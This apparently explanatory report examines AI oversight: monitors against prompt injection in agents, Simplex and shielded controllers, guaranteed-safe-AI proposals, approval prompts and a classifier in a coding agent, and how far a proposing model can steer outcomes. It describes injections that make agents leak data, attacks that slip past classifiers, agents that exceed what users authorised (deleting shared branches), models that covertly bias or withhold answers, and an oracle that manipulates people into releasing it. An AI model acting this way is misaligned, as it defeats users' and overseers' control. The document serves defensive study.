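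Dongol proves a guarantee for agents that fix their plan before reading untrusted content. Suppose an agent looks up Alice's account number, reads an email and shows her a summary. An instruction in the email could make it fetch a web address that contains the number. The defence is to take away every tool that an injection could use as soon as the agent reads untrusted content, and never give them back. The theorem compares this agent with an identical one whose model ignores injections:

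if an attacker can tell two possible values of Alice's data apart by watching the real agent, some input would also let the attacker tell them apart by watching the other one.

The computer-checked proof covers every text an attacker might write and every way the model might interpret it. It assumes that each injection triggers a single call, that secrets don't affect when the model obeys, and that no call bypasses the monitor. The tools must also be removed before the first untrusted text arrives, because otherwise the model could act on the text before they are gone.

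However, the guarantee covers only leaks, so the false pressure report would not violate it. An agent that loses its email tool can't answer the message it has just read, but this doesn't violate the guarantee either, and even a monitor that blocks everything satisfies it.

A defence whose reliability is known only from measurement can stop harms that no rule describes. With Qwen2.5-7B, a detector combined with marking of untrusted text stopped all 156 attacks, including the false report that got past the strictest monitor 12 times, and the agent completed every ordinary task. With the smaller model, the same defence let through 10% of attacks and the agent completed 37% of ordinary tasks, compared with 1% and 71% under the monitor. Rates measured on one model therefore don't reliably predict rates on another.

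*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts that better models can stop many attacks and that outside controls have drawbacks. But if the monitor works correctly, tightening a rule never allows an action that the old rule blocked, while retraining a model doesn't guarantee this.

Using both the monitor and the detector helps against ordinary attacks, and in Aljumaily and colleagues' tests the two together stopped every attack on both models. But in the simulation with a model that obeyed every injection, 23% of attacks succeeded with or without the detector.

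A guarantee is most justified for payments and machine settings, where one harmful action can do serious damage and a limit is easy to write as a rule. Usually no rule can enforce that a report is true, so the best available evidence is a low measured failure rate.

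## Do the guarantees hold for machines in the physical world?

The most important rule for a machine is often easy to write, such as "never hit the obstacle". This is a safety property in Schneider's sense, so in principle a monitor can enforce it. But a car can't stop instantly, so a monitor that acts only when the next action would cause a collision acts too late. The monitor has to predict how the car will move, so its guarantee depends on the model used for that prediction.

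### A simple controller behind a complex one

The standard design is the *Simplex architecture*, which Lui Sha described in the 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". It combines two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other (Crenshaw, 2008).

In one of Sha's examples, a slow but reliable sorting method takes over whenever a fast program's output fails a check. A Simplex system for machines has to step in earlier, because a machine can't take back a movement the way a computer can sort a list again.

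The Simplex architecture has three parts. The *advanced controller* normally runs the machine and can be a neural network that nobody has verified. The *baseline controller* is simple enough for engineers to prove that it is safe. The monitor decides which controller runs the machine. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state *recoverable* if the baseline controller can keep the machine safe from that state onward. The monitor lets the advanced controller run only as long as the machine will still be in a recoverable state at the next check.

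### Stopping before an obstacle

Suppose a car is driving at speed v towards a stationary obstacle. The baseline controller does only one thing, which is to brake at a rate a until the car stops. The brakes take r seconds to respond, and the car keeps its speed during that time. The distance it needs to stop is

s(v) = vr + v²/(2a).

A car moving at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) travels 4 metres during a 0.2-second delay and another 40 metres while braking at 5 m/s². Its state is therefore recoverable if the obstacle is at least 44 metres away.

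The monitor has to switch earlier than that, because it checks only every 0.1 seconds. If the car can accelerate at up to 3 m/s², it could travel 2.0 metres before the next check and reach 20.3 m/s. It would then need 45.3 metres to stop. So at 20 m/s the monitor must start braking when the obstacle is less than 47.3 metres away.

At greater distances, the advanced controller can take any action. The calculation doesn't depend on how the controller works, so engineers can replace it with a new neural network without a new proof, provided the car and its brakes stay the same.

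The monitor can also return control. By the time the car has slowed to 5 m/s, it has 5.8 metres left and the switching distance has fallen to 4.4 metres. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the monitor switches back once the system is safe and stable. In practice, the monitor needs extra margin before switching back, or the two controllers could alternate several times a second.

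Aircraft use the same design. Auto GCAS keeps aircraft from flying into the ground. Its backup is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls up, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021).

For many machines, no short formula gives the recoverable states. Engineers can compute an approximation in advance, but *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that checks based on one are limited by its accuracy and can be too cautious. The monitor then takes over when it doesn't need to. Several backups can help. For example, a car that can steer around an obstacle as well as brake can recover from shorter distances.

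*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removed the need to prove in advance that the backup is safe. Before each action, a monitor predicts the path the machine would follow if it took that action and then switched to a new plan from the backup. If the whole path is safe, the monitor allows the action and saves the plan. Otherwise, the machine follows the last plan that passed. The backup can therefore be a neural network too. In a case study with groups of F-16 aircraft, neural networks sometimes gave unsafe commands, but the aircraft provably avoided collisions.

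The guarantee also depends on the monitor and the backup running. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the advanced controller. If the operating system crashes and stops the monitor, the guarantee is lost. In the car example, the margin covers one interval between checks, so a single missed check could use it up.

### Shielding a machine while it learns

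In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and learns from the rewards. Without protection, it might have to take a dangerous action, such as driving off a cliff, to learn to avoid it. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) prevent this with a *shield*, which they compute before training from a safety rule and a simplified model of the environment.

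The computation treats the environment as an opponent in a game. It starts with all the states that don't break the rule. It then removes every state in which the opponent has a move that leaves the learner no way to reach one of the remaining states. It repeats this until there is nothing left to remove:

Wₖ₊₁ = the states in Wₖ from which, whatever the environment does, some action leads to a state in Wₖ.

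The shield allows an action only if it is certain to lead to a state in the final set.

Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car that is heading for a cliff and has to slow down long before it reaches the edge. Suppose the car's speed is a whole number of squares per step and can change by at most one each step. At speed 2 with no squares left, the car will go over the edge even if it slows down, so the first round removes this state. At speed 3 with two squares left, it can slow only to 2, which uses both squares and puts it in the state just removed, so the second round removes this state too.

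The completed computation shows that a car at speed 3 needs at least three squares ahead of it. If it has five, the shield makes it slow down, because another step at speed 3 would leave only two.

The shield can either give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from or let it choose freely and replace only unsafe choices. Both versions protect the machine as soon as training begins, whatever learning method it uses. In simulated tests, shielded learners did at least as well as unshielded ones, perhaps because they lost less time to disasters.

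The model can be rough, but it has to include everything the real environment might do. Suppose the road near the cliff is icy and the car sometimes fails to slow down. If the model leaves this out, the shield will let the car reach speed 3 with three squares left, and one skid will take it over the edge.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend this kind of guarantee to much more capable AI systems. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose three components:

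- A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world.
- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification, as long as the world model is right.

For the car, these are the equations of motion, the rule against collisions and the proof that switching at 47.3 metres is early enough. The guarantee can be absolute, an upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate of that limit that improves with more computation.

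Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models from level 0, no model, to level 5, where the specification holds in every possible world and needs no model. A learned simulator that nobody can inspect is level 1, and a model that human experts have fully audited is level 3. They also grade specifications, from level 0 to level 7, which would cover everything people might want in every context. Most of the systems in this section use handwritten rules for a few simple properties, which are level 3 on that scale, so the programme's higher levels are far beyond current practice.

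The paper argues that testing alone is not enough for dangerous systems. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without needing help, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles, but only under the same conditions. Those conditions could change if other drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them. The paper also compares AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better engineering theory later cut the rate to below 0.4%. This drop is good evidence for using mathematical models, but weaker evidence for proofs, since engineers also rely on safety margins and inspections.

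### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on Safeguarded AI, a programme based on these ideas. David Dalrymple designed it around a "gatekeeper" that would check an AI system's output before anyone used it in settings such as an energy network or a clinical trial. He hoped that successful demonstrations would build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers. In April 2025, the University of Oxford announced that nine teams across the UK would work on guarantees for safety-critical uses (*Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, 2025).

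ARIA had set aside £18 million to develop specialized machine learning for the programme, but cancelled this plan in late 2025 and moved the money to software tools for writing and checking formal models and proofs. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have the necessary abilities anyway.

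Nora Ammann, who took over as director, published a revised plan, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. It says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and makes cybersecurity the first application. ARIA also dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications, though existing projects could finish.

As of December 2026, ARIA was still building the tools, and the programme is due to end in late 2027. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, eight new projects with £22 million will test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. On the physical side, one team has interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of those chains and begun developing products with companies. ARIA does not describe any physical machine that already runs under one of the programme's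 guarantees.

Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids and water systems. Such a firewall would protect machines from attackers, but it wouldn't show that the machines behave safely.

### What the model leaves out

If the road is wet, the car may brake at only 2.5 m/s² instead of the 5 m/s² the proof assumes. The monitor still switches at 47.3 metres, and in the worst case the car hits the obstacle at about 52 km/h. The proof is correct, but its guarantee doesn't cover this case.

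Andrew Dickson objects to the whole approach in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, arguing that proofs apply to systems of symbols and that no engineered system today comes with a proof of how it will behave in the physical world. His main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to rule out certain faults in the lander's software but proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one estimate software accounts for only about 20% of the risk.

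Dickson expects the gap to be much larger for the threats that worry AI researchers most. He argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating years of its effects on a human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. Even a perfect simulation would need detailed initial measurements of a real body. People would also have to confirm that the physical machine matched the one in the proof, including its wiring.

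He also doubted that AI would help with modelling in time. AI has since become very good at writing proofs, as the Riemann proof shows, but nobody can learn from this how hard a particular car can brake on a wet road.

Among other replies, Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, it can give an upper bound of 50 degrees instead of predicting the exact temperature. For the car, the model could give a lower bound of 2.5 m/s² on braking. The monitor would then have to switch at 88.5 metres, and the guarantee would hold on both dry and wet roads.

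A cautious model makes the car brake much too early on dry roads, and each further uncertainty makes it brake even earlier. If the obstacle might roll towards the car at up to 2 m/s, the monitor has to switch at about 105 metres just to ensure that the car has stopped before they touch. A cautious model can also leave something out, such as ice.

Another reply is that the guarantee can be a probability. Martinez Suñe, who now works on the ARIA programme, objects to Dickson's claim that its supporters promise a failure rate of zero. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that is proved safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

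(1 − ε)ⁿ.

The car's monitor checks ten times a second, or 36,000 times an hour. With an ε of one in a million, the formula guarantees a safe hour with probability 96%, but ten safe hours with probability only 70%. The proof doesn't give a value for ε. Someone has to estimate it from data about brakes and roads, so the guarantee is no more certain than that estimate.

Because the guarantee weakens over time, Ammann suggests verifying a system for short periods and stopping it or switching to a safe mode if the next check fails. A monitor can also compare what happens with what the model predicted, and switch to the backup if they differ. If the car has braked gently a few times on the wet road, the monitor can detect the weaker braking and increase the switching distance. But if the weaker braking first shows up during an emergency stop, the monitor detects it too late to increase the distance.

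The most modest reply is that guarantees are meant for particular, well-understood settings. A reader of Dickson's post pointed out that the original proposal for DNA machines was narrower than the one Dickson attacked. A machine that provably can't make listed pathogens only has to compare sequences with the list, which doesn't require simulating a human body. It would still make a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list.

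Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where researchers drafted *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, thinks this reply concedes too much. In a comment on Ammann's post, he complains that supporters talk about closed, well-understood domains when arguing that the approach is feasible, but about near-future AI in general when arguing that it is important. He calls the approach "vaporware" and wants to see a working demonstration. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he supports using AI to build verified software, but not as a substitute for other AI safety work.

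Dalrymple and colleagues answer that any AI powerful enough to carry out complicated, dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. However, an AI could predict well without having a model that people can read and audit, and they accept that models of human behaviour may have to trade accuracy for clarity. They also argue that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That helps people find a wrong assumption about brakes, for example, but not a hazard that nobody thought of.

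This objection is weaker in cybersecurity, where ARIA has moved the programme, because a formal model can describe software much more exactly than it can describe a road or a human body. However, ARIA says it made the move because of the speed of AI progress.

### When the check is learned too

For many robot tasks, nobody can write a useful model or specification. It would be hard to state in equations what makes a good grip on a soft toy. Robotics researchers have therefore begun to train the check as well.

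In *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models*, Hsieh, Zheng and colleagues (2026) start with a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into short sequences of robot movements. They let the robot attempt each task many times and record whether it succeeds. They then train a small neural network to predict success from the current images, the recent movements and the proposed next ones. In use, the model proposes two sequences, the network scores both, and the robot carries out the first eight movements of the higher-scoring one before the process repeats.

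On a real robot arm, with 50 attempts per task, this raised the success rate considerably:

| Task | Without the learned check | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Put a soft toy on a plate | 64% | 94% |
| Take a cube out of a drawer and close it | 38% | 52% |
| Put a strawberry in a closet and close the door | 32% | 56% |
| Average | 44.7% | 67.3% |

The improvement on the drawer task could be due to chance. In simulation, the average rose only from 78.8% to 82.3%. Choosing between the two sequences at random gave 77.5%, so the benefit came from the scores, not from having two proposals.

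The small network is also fast. It added about 5% to the decision time of 0.7 seconds. Using GPT-6 to choose took 7.4 seconds, long enough for a car at 20 m/s to travel almost 150 metres. The success rate was no higher, although GPT-6 received less information about earlier movements.

*DIVER* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) improves the training by giving more weight to moments when the model's proposals differ more. While an arm moves through empty space, the proposals are nearly identical, so the choice hardly matters. They differ much more just before the arm grasps something. DIVER improved success by up to 13.6% over taking a single proposal. It used one network for all the tasks in each benchmark, whereas Hsieh and colleagues needed a separate network for each task.

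These networks offer no guarantee, because they learn from past attempts and there is no known limit on how often they will be wrong in a new situation. They also can't reject both proposed sequences, so if both would knock over a glass, the robot still carries out one of them. The score predicts whether the task will succeed, not whether the movement is safe, though Hsieh and colleagues did count attempts as failures when a person had to intervene.

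Engineers can combine the two approaches, because Simplex assumes nothing about the advanced controller. The model and its learned check could propose the movements, while a verified monitor limits the arm's speed and keeps it away from people. Ammann's revised plan includes systems of this kind, with a main controller, a monitor and a backup. The proof would cover the limits on the arm's movement, but engineers would need trials to measure how often the strawberry reaches the closet.

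## How well do people decide when the model proposes?

When no rule captures what a user wants, the user can decide instead. Coding agents use an *approval prompt*, in which the software around the model shows the user a proposed action and waits for an answer before carrying it out. Claude Code originally did this for every file write and shell command, which Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls "a safe default". *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agents in use, also lists explicit user approval as Claude Code's control over higher-impact actions.

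Approval prompts keep the user in control only if the user reads the command. It was still reasonable to expect them to work. Ordinary software holds the action back until the user answers, so the model can't skip the prompt. The user also knows what the task is for, so they can refuse a command that breaks no written rule.

### Approval fatigue

Users approve almost everything the model proposes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an approval rate of 93%, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%.

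A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. If one proposed command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of commands. But users approve less often when Claude shows them a plan for a whole task, rejecting 39% of those plans.

Many users also switch the prompts off. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance. Many of these rules approve any Python program, which can do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips nearly all prompts.

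*Approval fatigue* is the usual explanation. People who see dozens of harmless requests a day stop paying attention to them.

### A dangerous command among routine ones

To measure attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a plainly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

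Anthropic gave the same commands to a classifier, a language model that approves or blocks actions. The published totals imply this breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the classifier stopped 89%. The testers would also have added little as a second check, since they refused only 6 of the 116 commands the classifier allowed.

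Testers did worse in longer sessions. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, though the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the fastest clickers.

The testers had no code of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than developers at work. But they knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were meant to be easy to recognize. More seriously, Anthropic gives no false rejection rate for this trial, and a decider that refused every command would have stopped 100% of the dangerous ones.

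Anthropic was also studying its own product and published the results in the announcement that made the classifier the default. The choice of commands could have favored the classifier, but it would have to be very lopsided to explain a gap between 14% and 89%.

### Real sessions and deliberate attacks

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded how much harm the agent did in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. The agent did serious harm, such as deleting rows from a production database, without an explicit request in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier.

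This comparison is weaker evidence than the trial because users chose their own mode. Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to production systems. If people follow that advice, manual sessions will include more work where a mistake does serious damage, even if the reviewers are just as good.

Two outside companies tested the classifier against attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its environment, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then tried attacks that Anthropic had no access to. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

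The other company, Trajectory Labs, ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 with the classifier on. Without it, an average of only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so nearly all of the resistance came from the models themselves. OpenAI's automatic reviewer helped its GPT-5.6 Sol more, cutting the success rate of attacks from 19% to 5.8%.

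Neither company put human reviewers through the same attacks, so these tests can't establish whether a classifier handles attacks better than people do.

### How the classifier decides

Anthropic calls the arrangement *auto mode*. It became the default for individual and team plans on August 14, 2026, and later for new terminal sessions generally. Willison quotes Anthropic staff as saying that almost everyone at the company uses it. Anthropic describes how it handles a proposed action:

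1. Fixed rules let through actions that only read files, and those that the user has approved in advance. Auto mode ignores very broad approvals, such as one for any Python program.
2. Edits to files inside the project also go through, because the user can review them later with version control.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, which first gives a quick yes or no. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
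4. If the quick answer is to block, the classifier considers the same action again, this time reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision.
5. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software hands the decision back to the user.

The classifier has to work out what the user authorized, which often doesn't include everything that would help with the task. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of development in a code repository), and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Auto mode is supposed to block deletions like this.

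The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so they can't persuade it to approve an action. It doesn't receive tool results either, which keeps out instructions hidden in a web page. Without those results, though, the classifier can't tell whether an agent trying to cancel job "abc123" looked that name up or invented it.

Anthropic measured the errors of an early version. On 10,000 tool calls by its employees, the quick answer alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second look cut this to 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted, the second look raised the share of dangerous actions let through from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true share after the second look could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

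In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) doesn't authorize the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions, but every change did more harm than good.

### An error rate in place of a guarantee

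The classifier is a learned model, so it can't come with a proof like LeanGuard's, and its users have to rely on a measured error rate. The approval prompt has no guarantee either, since people make mistakes, and before the trial there was little evidence of how often they did.

A measured rate applies only to actions like those tested. Ji and colleagues tested auto mode on requests that deliberately left the target or scope unclear. According to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, 81% of the unauthorized actions went ahead, and auto mode blocked 19.8% of the authorized ones. Some of the unauthorized actions were edits to project files, which never reach the classifier, but the classifier also missed 70% of the unauthorized actions that reached it.

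| Dangerous actions in the test | Share that auto mode let through |
|---|---|
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Apollo's attacks, after the improvements | 7% |
| 1,053 plainly dangerous commands from the trial | 11% |
| 52 real actions that went too far | 17% |
| Unauthorized actions under unclear requests | 81% |

The tests used different versions of auto mode, which may explain some of the spread, but differences in the actions tested probably explain more of it. Auto mode did well when the command looked dangerous and badly when the danger depended on what the user had meant.

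The risk per task can be higher than these rates because a blocked agent may try again, though the limit of three blocks in a row restricts this. Some fixed rules still apply alongside the classifier. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, a user's list of forbidden tools applies in every mode, and Claude Code doesn't automatically approve commands that it recognizes as deleting critical folders. Auto mode also has "hard denies" for actions such as sending private code to outsiders, but these depend on the classifier recognizing that an action belongs in the category.

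### Experts who take advice from machines

Even skilled people show *automation bias*, a tendency to accept an automated suggestion without looking for evidence against it, so the testers in the trial weren't necessarily careless. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a study in which 50 professional readers examined mammograms with and without a computer aid. The six most skilled readers detected significantly fewer of the difficult cancers with the aid. Six people is a small group, but the result suggests that skill doesn't protect against automation bias.

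People are also poor judges of how much a suggestion has influenced them. In another study that The Transmitter describes, researchers gave estate agents and undergraduates property listings with altered prices. The prices influenced both groups equally, but the students admitted this while the agents mostly denied it.

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes a similar experiment with AI advice, reported in full in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin. They asked 50 analysts to use Claude Code to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative and recommend whether to expand or end it. The analysts had to make four choices about method, each with two defensible options. One choice was whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent (Turner, *AI advice and expert judgment*, 2026).

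For each choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent argued honestly for that option, and the analysts did not know about the coin flip. They chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. When they later justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. About half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's.

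The agent's direct effect on the final recommendation was smaller and not statistically significant. But the coin flips for the four earlier choices alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

Both options in this study were defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake. But a signed recommendation usually counts as evidence of independent judgement, and in this study chance largely determined which option people recommended.

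The study covered a single task with artificial data, and the analysts were new to the subject. The researchers also registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, as KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) points out. Unlike ordinary agents, the agent in the study had instructions to take sides. But ordinary agents also favor some choices over others, and without such instructions the agent made the same five choices in 91% of runs.

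### Do the proposed remedies work?

Limiting the number of requests should help a little, since testers were more careful early in a session. But even then they approved about 83% of the dangerous commands, so a limit alone would not restore much control. The amount to review is also growing. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that even the company's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce.

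A classifier could reduce the requests much further if people reviewed only the actions it blocked. Suppose 10 of 10,000 proposed actions are dangerous. At the error rates that Anthropic published for the early version, the classifier would block about 8 of these and 40 harmless ones. It would allow the other two dangerous actions without review. About one in six requests would then be dangerous, instead of one in a thousand, so the reviewer would have more reason to read them. None of these studies tested whether people decide better under such conditions.

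Approving plans instead of steps also means fewer requests, and the 39% rejection rate suggests that people read plans more carefully. But users may reject a plan because they want something different, so this rate doesn't measure how often they notice danger. Anthropic's trial didn't test whether people would notice a dangerous step in a plan. The analysts in the October study faced the kind of choices that a plan contains and mostly went along with the agent.

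Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could ask for the expert's opinion before giving their own, or make the best case for every option, but they tested neither idea. Their results give some reason to doubt that asking first would be enough. According to KIberblick, analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed. Such cases were fairly rare, since the agent usually gave its opinion first.

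A system that asks people to approve only irreversible actions must first recognize them, which can be hard from the command alone. In an example from *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to update a database with the command `make migrate`, which also deletes three of the database's tables. Reversible actions can do lasting damage too if nobody notices them in time. In one system that Wu and colleagues tested, the agent saw a summary of its changes after each command and could undo them. It undid changes in 66 of 102 dangerous tasks, but 35% of the tasks still ended in harm.

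The remaining proposal is to show the exact action instead of the model's description of it, so that a misleading description can't hide what the user is approving. But the testers in Anthropic's trial saw the text of a plainly dangerous command, and 86% approved it. Even a careful reader may not know what a command like `make migrate` will do.

Wu and colleagues' system, Caper, therefore runs the command in a sandbox without network access and records which files changed and what the command tried to send. A language model then decides whether those effects fit the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise, it restores the earlier state and tells the agent why.

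The test used 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command deleted or overwrote important files. Each task had a safe version with the same request and command, but harmless code behind the command.

| What the deciding model received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Command only | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| Whole conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Whole conversation and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
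| Whole conversation and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Command and observed effects | 1.0% | 0% |

Without the observed effects, the model could prevent harm only by also blocking most of the safe twins. Auto mode blocked only 3.9% of the twins, but 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. Wu and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Luna as auto mode's classifier instead of Anthropic's model, so these figures apply more to the design than to the product.

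A language model made the decisions in this test, so it isn't known how much people would gain from the same information. A report that a database has shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes is easier to judge than the words `make migrate`, but a tired user can still approve it without reading. Malicious code might also detect the sandbox and run harmlessly until later, and neither of the benchmarks that Wu and colleagues used included an attacker who tried this. A sandbox also can't undo an email or a payment once it has gone out, so the reviewer has to judge the recipient and the content, or the amount, before it is sent.

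## How much influence does a model keep if it can only propose?

When several proposals would pass a checker, the model still determines which one takes effect. Suppose a hospital ward has a model propose staff rotas, and a checker accepts any rota that covers every shift and respects the limits on working hours. If 1,024 rotas would pass for one month, and only one gives a particular nurse every weekend off, a random choice among them would pick that rota about 0.1% of the time. A model that favoured the nurse, because of a quirk of its training or an instruction hidden in an email, could propose such a rota every month, and the checker would accept it.

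### Counting the choices

A *bit* is the amount of choice in picking one of two options. Ten such picks distinguish 2¹⁰ = 1,024 options, so each rota carries up to 10 bits of the model's choosing. If N proposals would pass, the number of bits is

log₂ N.

N also limits how far the model can steer events. For any outcome,

chance if the model chooses ≤ N × chance if someone draws one of the N at random.

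The nurse's weekends example reaches this limit, since making a 1-in-1,024 outcome 1,024 times as likely makes it certain (1,024 × 1/1,024 = 1). If only 32 rotas would pass (5 bits), the model could make any outcome at most 32 times as likely.

| What the checker accepts | Proposals that would pass | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| The sorted version of a list of numbers | 1 | 0 |
| Two factors of 8,051, in either order | 2 | 1 |
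| A whole percentage from 0 to 100 | 101 | 6.7 |
| A function name of 30 letters, digits or underscores | about 10⁵⁴ | 179 |
| A 500-word report with two acceptable choices for each word | 2⁵⁰⁰ | 500 |
| A 10,000-line program with two acceptable ways to write each line | 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 10,000 |

The last two rows use round numbers for illustration, and real reports and programs probably leave the model more choice. The function names are like those in the coding agent whose safety Willison doubted, and 179 bits is enough for a short instruction.

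A count of bits doesn't measure how much a choice matters. A yes-or-no answer about whether to operate on a patient is one bit, while thousands of bits in a program's variable names may affect nobody. The count is also an upper limit, because a model that always words things the same way uses few of the bits available to it.

A tighter specification leaves the model fewer bits of influence. Requiring the smaller factor first leaves only one acceptable answer for 8,051. Requiring the rota with the least overtime would also remove much of the choice, but the checker would have to confirm that no better rota exists, and there is often no quick way to check such claims.

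### Proposals that never appear

A model can also influence the result by withholding an answer. Even if only one answer would pass the check, the model can either give it or withhold it, which leaves the model one bit of influence per question. AlphaProof Nexus left 344 of its 353 Erdős problems unsolved. Nothing suggests that it withheld proofs, but Lean could not have detected it if it had, because Lean checks only the proofs it receives.

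What a model withholds matters more when a person chooses from its suggestions. If a model picks five of 100 job applicants for interview, it chooses among about 75 million possible shortlists, which amounts to 26 bits of selection. The manager who then hires one of the five adds only 2.3 bits. If the best applicant was among the other 95, the manager can't tell from the shortlist. The manager could read a random sample of the rejected applications to estimate how often this happens.

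### When advice amounts to action

In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom considered whether an *oracle*, a very capable AI that only answers questions, would be safe. People decide what to do with an oracle's answers, so the safety argument assumes that people can judge the answers well. The paper concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

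The main objection is that advice people routinely follow is action in all but name. If a clinic gives every patient the dose that a model recommends, the model sets the doses, even though a doctor signs each prescription. Approval fatigue makes this more likely, but it can happen with attentive people too. In the experiment where a coin flip determined an agent's advice, analysts followed the advice 86% of the time. If they followed both kinds of advice equally often, the standard formula from information theory gives

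1 + 0.86 log₂ 0.86 + 0.14 log₂ 0.14 ≈ 0.42 bits

of influence per choice. It would have been 0 if the analysts had ignored the agent and 1 if they had always obeyed it. Their own judgement therefore removed a little over half of the agent's influence by this measure.

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) considers the most extreme form of the objection. It assumes that an oracle has unlimited intelligence and maximizes its reward, and that at least one possible answer would lead people to release the oracle and so earn it the highest reward. Such an oracle would always give that answer. These assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, because a design that is safe under them should also be safe under milder ones. Researchers in AI control also design oversight on the assumption that a model may work against it.

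### A fixed list of answers

One of Armstrong and O'Rourke's two remedies is the *low-bandwidth oracle*, which can give only answers from a list people have drawn up. People still read the answer and act on it, but the safety argument now depends on the list containing nothing dangerous, rather than on people resisting persuasion. The list might be just "yes" and "no", or every message shorter than the shortest one people think could do harm.

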